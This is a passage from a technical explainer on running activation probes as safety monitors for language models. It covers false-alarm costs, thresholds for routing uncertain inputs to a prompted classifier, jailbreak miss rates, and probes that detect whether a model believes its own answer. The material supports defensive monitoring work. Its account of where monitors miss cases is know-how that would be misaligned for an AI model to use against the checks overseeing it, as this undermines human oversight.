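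When a monitor handles a lot of traffic, most of the work of checking flags goes to false alarms. At a million inputs a day, a false-alarm rate of 1% sends about 10,000 inputs to a slower check. Suppose the probe is confidently wrong on 100 inputs a day and the full-activation score flags 60 of them. About one flag in 170 is a real error. If a person spent five minutes on each flag, the review would take more than 800 hours a day. A language model could review the flags with about 1% of the compute it would need to read every input, if the flagged inputs are of typical length.

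The best threshold depends on these costs. If a second check costs c, catches a fraction r of the probe's errors, and avoids a loss of L for each one it catches, then it is worthwhile when

P(error) × r × L > c

With c = 0.02, r = 0.8 and L = 10, the developer should check any input with more than a 0.25% chance of error. A distance score does not provide this probability, so the developer has to estimate it from labelled inputs with similar distances.

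### Sending uncertain inputs to a slower classifier

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind paired their cyberattack probe with a prompted classifier, a language model given written instructions to judge whether a request is harmful. The system treats a request as harmless if the probe's score is below a lower threshold and as harmful if it is above an upper one. The language model classifies the requests that score in between.

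The researchers chose the thresholds to minimize an error that weighted false alarms on ordinary prompts by 50, missed attacks by 5, and false alarms on harmless cybersecurity questions by 2. The weighted error was 2.64% for the probe alone and 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash alone. A pair that sent about 8% of prompts to Flash had a lower error than either. The researchers report that a pair can beat Flash at roughly a fiftieth of its cost, although the error bars are wide and most overlap. Beyond a certain point, sending more prompts to the language model made the results worse. The more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro was no better as a partner than Flash at any level of spending.

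Pairing Flash with the probe probably works because they make different mistakes. Flash missed 13.5% of attacks spread over several turns, compared with 26.3% for the probe. On known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safeguards), Flash missed 8.7% and the probe 2.4%. Each missed 8.6% of short, direct attacks.

This design does not address aliasing, because it sends only inputs with intermediate scores to the language model. If the upper threshold is 0.9, the language model never sees the coin-flips scored 0.95. A full-activation check could also send it flagged inputs, whatever their score. If the check flags 1% of prompts beyond the 8% already sent, the cost of running the language model rises by about an eighth. To find out whether this is worthwhile, the developer could compare it with spending the same amount on a wider band of intermediate scores. Kramár and colleagues did not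 test such a check.

### When there is no better judge

Sometimes no slower check is more reliable than the probe. For example, a probe may be used to detect whether a model believes its own answer, which a text-only classifier can't directly observe. In such cases, the developer has to decide in advance what the system does with a flagged input.

*Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes software that can run a probe during generation and stop the response before the next token, or run it alongside generation and record a warning without slowing the response. If a probe takes too long, the operator's settings determine whether the request continues or stops. Operators face the same choice when a probe returns a score but a full-activation check suggests that the score is unreliable.

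How serious each error is can guide this choice. The earlier alarm threshold of 1/20 suits a monitor whose misses are much worse than its false alarms. With that threshold, if the full-activation interval runs from 0.3 to 0.7, the system should raise an alarm even if the probe's score of 0.95 is wrong. If the interval runs from 0.02 to 0.6, it includes the threshold, so the evidence doesn't settle the decision, and blocking the request is the cautious option. If false alarms are the worse error, the cautious option is to let the request through and record it.

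Trying to correct the model automatically is riskier. In *Detection Without Correction*, changing the activations to steer the model away from false answers failed on all seven models tested. Goel and colleagues found that asking the model again, or replacing an earlier step in its reasoning, made correct answers wrong about as often as it fixed wrong ones. Their best method, which generated alternative continuations and picked one, fixed four answers on Llama-3.1-8B and made none wrong, but that is very few cases.

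The developer can at least test the flags by labelling random samples of flagged and unflagged inputs. As before, 150 labels from each group are enough to estimate the probe's error rate in that group to within 0.1. Rare errors need larger samples, or a comparison that counts only confident decisions. If the probe is wrong no more often on flagged inputs than on unflagged ones, the check is not finding the probe's errors, and the developer can switch the check off.
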